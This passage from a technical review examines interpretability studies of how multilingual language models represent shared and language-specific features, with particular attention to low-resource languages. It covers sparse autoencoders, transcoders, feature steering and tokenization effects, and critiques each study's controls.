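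One feature intervention did work, and it targeted sentence content. The researchers separated the features active in at least 90% of a language pair's sentences from those specific to individual sentences. At layer 16, removing the sentence-specific features from the copied activation improved the translation by 4.6 points on chrF++, a ChrF variant scored out of 100. From layer 17 on, removing them made the translation worse, by 18.5 points at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of random active features gave worse translations at every reported layer. This is fairly good evidence that SAE features carry the meaning of a sentence in the later layers, although all the translations in this test were into English.

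### Removing language identity from search embeddings

Search is a better test of shared content, because a passage and its translation should get similar vectors only if those vectors represent meaning in a similar way. A search engine ranks passages by how closely their vectors match the query's. *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses the embedding model multilingual-e5-large, which tends to rank passages in the query's language higher. For Chinese queries, an average of 17 of the top 20 results were irrelevant Chinese passages, and 0.4 were irrelevant passages in the other nine languages.

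They trained an SAE on these vectors and masked the features that fired on at least 99.9% of a language's texts, including features that reached this rate in two or more languages. After masking, irrelevant Chinese passages took up about five places, and irrelevant passages in other languages took up about eight.

The table shows recall on passages from Belebele, a reading benchmark built on FLORES. Each passage exists in all ten languages, and recall is the share of those ten versions that appear in the top 20 results. "Reconstruction alone" means passing the vector through the SAE without masking anything.

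| Query language | Original vectors | Reconstruction alone | Language features masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.746 |
| Chinese | 0.265 | 0.273 | 0.682 |
| Hindi | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.410 |
| Russian | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.196 |
| Average of ten | 0.496 | 0.502 | 0.628 |

Reconstruction alone barely changed the results, so the gain comes from the masking. Removing the dominant directions from every vector, regardless of language, also helped little on average. Some of the improvement may still come from masking features common to all text, since the mask includes them.

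These results suggest that the identity features obscured shared content in the vectors. Hindi, the language closest to low-resource in this set, gained much less than Chinese on Belebele. On XQuAD, a second benchmark with six languages, Hindi's recall rose from 0.775 to 0.900, almost level with English at 0.922. Its low score on Belebele therefore can't simply be due to the model lacking Hindi concepts. Russian also scores very low on Belebele but has the highest recall on XQuAD, so the benchmark itself probably affects the ranking.

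### Ablating shared grammar features

Brinkmann and colleagues ablated shared concept features in Llama 3 8B and in Aya-23 8B, a Cohere model built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical property, such as number in Turkish, they trained a classifier to predict the property from the middle layer's activations, then found the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. Different languages shared up to half of these features for the same property, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

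A feature counted as multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama 3 cut the classifiers' average performance to 61%. Ablating only the quarter that mattered in the most languages cut it to 64%, so these widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. The classifiers depended much less on features that were on only one language's list.

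The overlap was similar in both models, although more than 90% of Llama 3's training text is English and Aya-23's is balanced across languages. This counts against the idea that a model needs balanced training data to develop shared grammar features. But the SAEs were trained on 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mainly English text collection, which favours shared features over single-language ones. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the SAEs reconstruct other languages well, which makes the problem less serious.

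The classifiers also measure what information someone can read from an activation, which the model may not use when it writes. To test what the model uses, Brinkmann and colleagues clamped one hand-picked feature for each property while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. With 64 examples per setting, clamping often changed a singular to a plural or the present tense to the past, and rarely affected other properties.

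In some cases, however, one feature was not enough, or the output became nonsense. The steering strength had to be adjusted for each property and language, and some features with a large influence on a classifier had little effect on the generated text. Even so, the results are good evidence that the four languages share some grammar features that the model uses. None of the four is low-resource, and a language that the model has barely learned is unlikely to be among its 23 supported languages.

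### Transferring reasoning features

Strengthening a shared feature that fires too weakly in a low-resource language should help the model in that language, but it should do little if the model never connected the language to the concept. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried this with mathematics and psychology questions in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

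They describe their main target languages (Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili) as low-resource. However, Thai has more monolingual text than Hindi in the public counts of Goyal and colleagues, and Korean and Vietnamese text isn't scarce either, so Swahili is the most relevant of the four. They later added Bengali and Telugu.

They first collected problems that a model solved in English but not in, say, Korean, and recorded the strongest feature on each token of its written reasoning. They kept features that were strongest somewhere in the successful English answers and never in the failed Korean ones. They then discarded the more frequent half and the rarest tenth, because the most frequent features tend to reflect general habits of writing. The boost for each feature is the difference between its average strength in correct English answers and in correct Korean ones:

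$$w_f = \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{English}} - \bar{z}_f^{\,\text{Korean}}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \sum_{f \in \mathcal{C}} w_f\,\mathbf{d}_f$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of chosen features. They added the same sum at layer 20 on every token the model generated. The table shows Gemma's results on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and MGSM, a set of school word problems. The last column converts the change in accuracy into a number of problems.

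| Test | Language | Before | After | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (311 problems) | Thai | 48.2% | 49.2% | 3 |
| MATH500 | Korean | 49.2% | 52.4% | 10 |
| MATH500 | Vietnamese | 48.2% | 51.8% | 11 |
| MGSM (250 problems) | Thai | 78.4% | 82.4% | 10 |
| MGSM | Korean | 76.4% | 78.4% | 5 |
| MGSM | Swahili | 75.6% | 79.2% | 9 |
| MGSM | Bengali | 75.6% | 81.2% | 14 |
| MGSM | Telugu | 74.4% | 75.6% | 3 |

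Every score rose, which would be unlikely if steering had no effect. But the gains are small, and the three extra problems solved in Telugu could easily be due to chance. On the psychology questions, Gemma's accuracy in Swahili rose from 8.3% to 10.3%. Each question has ten options, so steering raised accuracy from slightly below the level of random guessing to about that level.

### The controls on the transfer

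Song and colleagues ran their main controls on MATH500 with Gemma. They steered with random features and with the chosen features in reverse. They also suppressed the chosen features while the model solved the problems in English, where its normal accuracy is 56.9%.

| Intervention | Thai set | Korean set | Vietnamese set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, target language | 48.2% | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| Chosen features added | 49.2% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
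| Random features added | 47.8% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Chosen features reversed | 46.6% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| Chosen features suppressed, in English | 54.0% | 50.2% | 52.1% |
| Random features suppressed, in English | 55.2% | 55.1% | 55.5% |

In Vietnamese, random features helped slightly more than the chosen ones, so there is no reason to credit the chosen features with the gain. In Thai, the gain was three more problems solved. Only Korean shows a clear advantage over random features, and suppressing the Korean set also hurt English most. Song and colleagues' conclusion that the controls fail to reproduce the effect is too strong for Vietnamese.

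They did not report these controls for Swahili, Bengali or Telugu, the languages where the question matters most. They did compare their method with adding a plain difference of mean activations, without an SAE. On MGSM in Swahili, the plain difference reached 80.0% and the chosen features reached 79.2%. The Swahili gain may be real, but it does not depend on picking out particular features.

The boost could also have helped by making the model answer in English, which it handles better. Song and colleagues checked this with a language-identification program, and the share of text in the intended language changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in 37 of 40 settings. The largest exception was Vietnamese with features taken from Spanish, where the share fell from 99.0% to 89.7%. The selection rule picks features that are prominent in one language and absent in the other, which is also true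 of identity features, so some Spanish identity features were probably included.

Of the 28 features chosen for the English and Korean set, three fired only on English words ("of", "the" and "to"). The other 25 fired in both languages, and several of those responded to ideas such as quantity or equality. Many fired more weakly in Korean, including one whose peak activation was 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean.

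Song and colleagues see the weaker firing in Korean as support for their view that the model has the relevant features but doesn't activate them enough. However, they chose features that were prominent in English and never the strongest in the failed Korean answers, so the weaker firing is partly a result of the selection. It is more informative that 25 of the 28 features fire in Korean at all. The comparison of English and Malayalam phrases in Gemma 2 2B had the same selection problem.

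The Korean result is decent evidence that shared features exist and fire unreliably, because adding a direction taken from English could hardly improve Korean answers unless later layers also used that direction in Korean. The evidence from Bengali is weaker. Features chosen for Korean raised the Bengali MGSM score from 75.6% to 78.8%, a gain of eight problems, and so did features chosen for Thai, although neither choice involved Bengali. The same features gained one or two problems in Telugu.

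A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one. Telugu may lack the shared features, the boost may have been the wrong size, or the SAE, which has only 16,384 features, may have missed the ones that matter. Feature selection also used answer correctness on the benchmarks themselves, which could inflate the gains.

A better experiment would choose features on half of the problems and test them on the other half, using random features that fire equally often as a control. It should also compare, without steering, how strongly the features fire on Telugu problems that the model solves and on those it fails. If they fire more strongly on the solved problems, after matching for difficulty, weak activation is a plausible cause of the failures. If they hardly fire on either, the model is probably solving the problems some other way.

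## Models trained on controlled language mixtures or on one language

Researchers can't easily attribute weak Telugu features in Gemma to scarce training text without knowing how much Telugu text the model was trained on. They can control that amount by training their own models. Harrasse and colleagues trained models on five languages, varying Arabic's share of the training text from 2.5% to 20% across models. Other researchers have tracked a bilingual model through its training or compared models trained on one language each.

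### Cross-layer transcoders

Harrasse and colleagues examined their models with cross-layer transcoders, whose features predict feed-forward outputs instead of reconstructing an activation as an SAE does. For features in layer $i$ and the output of layer $j$, the computation is

$$\mathbf{f}_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{E}_i\,\mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{a}_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}_j = \mathbf{c}_j + \sum_{i \leq j} \mathbf{D}_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

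Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the input to the feed-forward step of layer $i$ on one token, $\mathbf{f}_i$ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_j$ is the predicted output of layer $j$. The matrix $\mathbf{E}_i$ is the encoder, $\mathbf{D}_{ij}$ turns the features of layer $i$ into their contribution to layer $j$, and $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{c}_j$ are constants. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. A single feature with one output direction per layer can then represent a concept that would otherwise appear as a separate feature in each layer's SAE.

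This makes it easier to trace how a model reaches an answer. Harrasse and colleagues held the model's nonlinear steps, including attention, fixed for a given prompt, so that the features' effects on one another add up. They kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the predicted token, and grouped by hand those that seemed to have the same function. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph.

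The training data for each transcoder was about 200 million tokens, sampled equally from the five languages. Arabic therefore made up a fifth of the transcoder's training tokens, even when it made up only 2.5% of the model's. If Arabic features are missing, the transcoder's training data is an unlikely cause. That cause is harder to rule out for most SAEs on Gemma and Llama. The transcoders' fit was fairly loose, however, because training stopped once a transcoder explained more than 70% of the variance.

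### English at 20% to 90%

The main models use the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Each was trained on 3.55 billion tokens of web text. For four models, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese shared the rest equally. A fifth model was trained on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, so imbalances in the models' training data did not affect it.

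Harrasse and colleagues averaged the entropy scores in each layer, using the version based on the 100 sequences that activated each feature most strongly. In every mixture, the average was low in the first layers, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. They call this curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U. In the model without English, the average peaked in layers 5 and 6.

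This is good evidence that shared features don't require English as a hub. The paper's description of the shared space as a "fundamental architectural property" is too strong. Four-layer models trained on simple stories translated into all five languages had about the same score in every layer.

The curve gives little information about the scarce languages because it averages over the features of all five languages. A feature that fires equally in four languages and never in Arabic has a normalized entropy of 0.86, compared with 1 for a feature that fires equally in all five, so the peak could look much the same even if Arabic had dropped out of most shared features. Harrasse and colleagues report low Arabic prediction error for the 90% model, but this does not rule out that possibility, since a model could predict Arabic text with features used only for Arabic.

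### A missing concept in Arabic

Individual prompts are more informative. In one, the models had to give the opposite of "men". When they answered correctly, the attribution graph contained a cluster of features for men and women. In Arabic, whether the cluster appeared depended on the training mixture.

| English share | Arabic share | Arabic tokens | Men-and-women cluster in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
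| 90% | 2.5% | 89 million | Missing |
| 70% | 7.5% | 266 million | Missing |
| 50% | 12.5% | 444 million | Present |
| 20% | 20% | 710 million | Present |

Adding the cluster's directions to the activations made the 90% model answer correctly in Arabic. Most of the other languages had the cluster at that mixture, so the model had learned the concept. Arabic text either did not activate it or activated it too weakly for it to remain after the graph was pruned. This result matches the first hypothesis, in an experiment where the researchers controlled the amount of text.

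The result still covers only one word pair. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 for the helpful cluster and from −30 to −1 for a competing cluster that copies "men" from the prompt, then used the values that worked. Trying so many values could produce the right word by luck, and they describe no test with random features to show how often that would happen.

More Arabic text did not remove the gap. In the 20% model, which was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, languages in non-Latin scripts still had weaker clusters for the antonym, so this difference needs another explanation. The model also failed an Arabic prompt that listed sports and asked for the category, until the researchers strengthened a cluster for saying "sports".

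### Words in fragments

Harrasse and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Their tokenizer splits Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. Token boundaries also match the boundaries between meaningful parts of words far less often in Arabic, scoring 0.10 compared with 0.42 in English. The Arabic for "the radar" becomes *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, which attaches the first letter of the noun to the article and splits the rest in two. English "reading" is split into its meaningful parts, *read* and *ing*.

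When words are split into pieces, the first layers, up to about layer 3, have to reassemble them before later layers can use their meaning. The more fragmented a language's words are, the weaker the connection from its tokens to the clusters that produce the answer (correlation −0.82). Five languages are too few to tell whether this is due to fragmentation, script or distance to English. The researchers checked that the shared vocabulary handles each language about as well as a separate tokenizer would, so they attribute the fragmentation to Arabic word structure.

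Balancing the tokenizer's training text did not solve the problem, so a low-resource language like Amharic or Zulu, which also builds long words from many parts, could be at the same disadvantage even in a model trained on plenty of its text.

### What fine-tuning changed

To find out what limits performance in the other languages, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on Arabic, Chinese or German, continued training the transcoder on the new model's activations, and compared each feature's direction before and after. The directions changed most in the late layers and hardly at all in layer 0. In the last layer, the most altered features raised the probability of words in the target language more than before, and their direction vectors were longer. The early layers also became better at assembling word fragments in Arabic and German, but worse in Chinese.

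They infer that the original model's late-layer features for these languages were too weak. This assumes that fine-tuning changes whatever was wrong. But training on any Arabic text should make Arabic output more likely, even in a model with no weakness in Arabic, and the features nearest the output are where that change would be expected. Fine-tuning the same model on English would provide a control. If the late layers changed most there too, the pattern would be little evidence of a failure in the original model.

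Fine-tuning on German also increased the number of Arabic features among those that changed a lot, which is hard to explain if it only repaired German.

### Language features and switching

In the 20% model, a few late-layer features each fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language, as language-identity features would. The exceptions are mostly at the start of a sequence, where English, French and German are hard to tell apart. The tokens and early-layer features linearly predict how strongly these late-layer features fire, so the model seems to identify the language in its early layers and use that information in later ones.

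Dominant languages have fewer identity features, in both the small models and Llama 3.2 1B. Andrylie and colleagues found the same for the five European languages their SAEs were trained on most, and that imbalance may have been the cause. Here the transcoders were trained on equal amounts of every language, which rules out that explanation. The result gives some support to the hypothesis that a language with less text in the model's training data gets more identity features. The design doesn't test degrees of scarcity, though, because the four smaller languages always had equal shares.

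Harrasse and colleagues tried to switch the output language by setting the original language's late-layer features to zero and adding the target language's features at the strengths they had on a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the target language well up the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or adjusting the strengths. The result is better than what *Language Defaults Before Content* achieved with SAE features in Gemma, but it is based on selected prompts, and no success rate is reported.

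The study reports that 77% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English when English is 20% of the text, and 84% when English is 90%. These figures conflict with the paper's definition of a language-specific feature, which requires at least half of the feature's active sequences to be in that language. A feature can meet that condition for two languages only if its active sequences divide exactly in half between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. The figures must come from some other rule, and they can't support the paper's claim that more English text pulls the other languages towards English.

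### Language-specific first, shared later

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, also varied the amount of training text, by examining one English–Japanese model with 1.8 billion parameters at six points in its training. At each point they trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12 of 24, using Wikipedia text that was half English and half Japanese. They labeled a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts on which it fired most strongly (up to 50) were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

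After 100 training steps, most features were mixed, but they seemed to fire on random fragments. By the middle of training, more features were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "known" and one for the Japanese word for "equipment". At the end, mixed features were common again, and many now responded to the same meaning in both languages, such as the definition of a term. The researchers judged meaning by hand for only 100 features at each point.

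If a model has barely learned a language such as Yoruba, Yoruba tokens may activate features more or less at random. Those features will also fire in other languages, so they will misleadingly score as shared.

The results also suggest that a model's features for a scarce language would not develop beyond token features. This inference is more speculative, because neither English nor Japanese was scarce. A large model can also link a scarce language's words to concepts it has already learned from English. Early in this training run, the model had not yet learned concepts that it could link to words in either language.

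### One model for each language

Multilingual models may share features simply because their languages use the same weights and vocabulary. Goldfish, a collection of small models for 350 languages, can be used to test this because each model was trained on only one language. The training text ranged from 5 MB to 1 GB per language, and 5 MB is a little over a million tokens at roughly four bytes per token.

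Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, proposed training a separate SAE on every layer of each model and asking which features recur. The three-page paper sets out the method but has no results. It would run the same FLORES sentences through two models and record the strength of each feature on each sentence. A matching algorithm would then pair every feature in one model with one in the other so that the total correlation is as high as possible. The average correlation of the pairs is the alignment score:

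$$\text{Align}(\ell_1,\ell_2,h) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} C_{ij}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the languages, $h$ is the layer, $K$ is the number of features, $M$ is the set of matched pairs and $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$. Zhou and Salhan would compare the score with one from shuffled sentences, then test whether it is higher for related languages and for languages in the same script. They expect the features that recur everywhere to include punctuation, numerals and structural markers, which would be shared features but not shared concept features.

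The plan for finding universal features needs to discard weak matches before clustering. It links matched features into clusters and calls a cluster universal if it includes at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages. But the matching gives every feature a partner in every other language, however weak the correlation, so without a cutoff every cluster will contain every language. The plan also needs a realistic upper limit on how well features can match, because even two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds would not match perfectly.

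A follow-up, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), reports results from whole activations rather than SAE features. It compares Goldfish models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 when sentences that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. Across 36 pairs among nine languages, the average last-layer CKA on FLORES translations was 0.78, compared with 0.17 for shuffled sentences. Languages with similar syntax aligned better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between syntactic distance and CKA. The SAE experiments were proposed to look for this relationship.

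Alignment also rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 MB to 1 GB. Part of the rise may come from model size, since the models trained on 5 and 10 MB have 39 million parameters and those trained on more text have 125 million. But alignment also rose between 5 and 10 MB, and between the two largest amounts of text, where model size stayed the same, so more text alone seems to help.

The researchers then paired English with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, and found gaps over the shuffled baseline of 0.39 to 0.58 in the last layer, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. They take this as confirmation for low-resource languages. But all four models had the 1 GB tier of text for the second language, the same amount as for English. The test shows that Swahili is as learnable as French given equal text, but it doesn't cover scarce text. The researchers' results with 5 MB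 are the better guide to scarcity, and alignment was weakest in those models.

The researchers argue that English text in the corpora can't explain alignment among the nine main languages, because it amounts to at most about 1 MB in each. But 1.54% of sampled lines in the Swahili corpus were English, which would be about 15 MB, three times the size of the smallest Goldfish training set. The estimates for Tagalog and Amharic are also above 5 MB.

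Similar activations in two models also don't guarantee that one multilingual model would share features between languages. Zhou and colleagues found that a single rotation maps one model's activations onto another's well enough to pick out the right translation 89% of the time. In a multilingual model, the activations for two languages could have the same arrangement but lie along different directions. An SAE would then learn separate features for each language, and both sets would be counted as language-specific.

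### Why the early layers look shared in some studies

Studies agree that the late layers are largely language-specific but disagree about the early layers, even for the same model. Andrylie and colleagues found that the most widely shared features in Llama 3.2 1B are in the early and middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues report that the early layers of this model are language-specific, and that feature sharing rises and then falls across its layers, as it does in their small models.

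| | SAE-LAPE | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 15, eight of them in Latin script | 5, three of them in Latin script |
| Activation read | Feed-forward output | Feed-forward input |
| Features counted | Only those that fire often | All, weighted by how often they fire |
| Score | Firing on all tokens | Firing in the 100 strongest sequences |
| Early layers | Widely shared | Language-specific |

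The frequency rule probably matters most. Many features in the first layers, especially layer 0, respond to a single token. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 such features, each firing on 0.1% of tokens in only one language, and two features for spaces and punctuation that each fire on 20% of tokens in every language. SAE-LAPE would exclude the 1,000 single-language features and count the layer as entirely shared. A plain average of the entropy scores would be 0.002, and an average weighted by firing rate would be 0.29.

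Harrasse and colleagues found that features look more language-specific when scored on only their 100 strongest sequences than when scored on every firing. The two scores differ mainly in the earliest layers, because a feature for one token also fires weakly on unrelated tokens, some of them in other languages. Scoring only the strongest sequences leaves out these weak firings.

The choice of languages has a smaller effect. A feature for a Latin letter sequence common to English, French and German can score at most 0.68 in the five-language sample, because it never fires in Arabic or Chinese. It could count as shared by eight languages in the larger sample. The activation site may also contribute, because the input to an early feed-forward step still consists largely of the token's own vector. Nobody has varied the site while holding the score fixed.

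Other results fit this account. The overlap measure used on Claude 3.5 Haiku counts each feature once, however often it fires, which gives token features a lot of weight. By this measure, the early layers were also language-specific. The Gemma 2 2B study that found the most multilingual features in layer 5 examined no earlier layers, so it could not have detected a dip there. Running SAE-LAPE on the published Llama transcoders would be an easy way to check how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

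### How well a scarce language in a small model represents Yoruba

Arabic makes up 2.5% of the text, a thirty-sixth as much as English. This imbalance is mild compared with public counts of monolingual text, in which French has about 270 times as much as Yoruba. But Arabic's 89 million tokens are also very few in absolute terms. In the corpus of the English–Japanese model that Inaba and colleagues studied, Chinese makes up only about 0.02% of the text, but that is 0.3 billion of 1.7 trillion tokens, more than three times Arabic's count. Whether a language's share of the text or its number of tokens determines which features it gets is an open question. The five-language models can't be used to answer it because the two always change together.

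Arabic had several other advantages that Yoruba lacks in a large commercial model. The tokenizer and the transcoder were both trained on balanced text, and Arabic shared the model with only four other languages. Good Arabic web text is also easy to find, whereas text in a small language often contains a lot of English, as the Swahili corpus does.

The small model was trained on 3.55 billion tokens in total, while a large model is trained on far more English, from which it can learn concepts that a language with little data could use. A large model might therefore need fewer than 444 million Arabic tokens to connect "men" with "women", so the threshold in the table can't be assumed to hold for other models.

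Arabic also had no close relative in the mixture. A real model may reuse features learned from Hindi when it processes Marathi, while Yoruba has no close relative with as much training data. Training two models with Marathi at 1%, one with Hindi and one without, would measure how much a related language helps. Harrasse and colleagues have released their code, so the experiment would mainly require computing time, which came to thousands of GPU-hours for the original set of models and transcoders.
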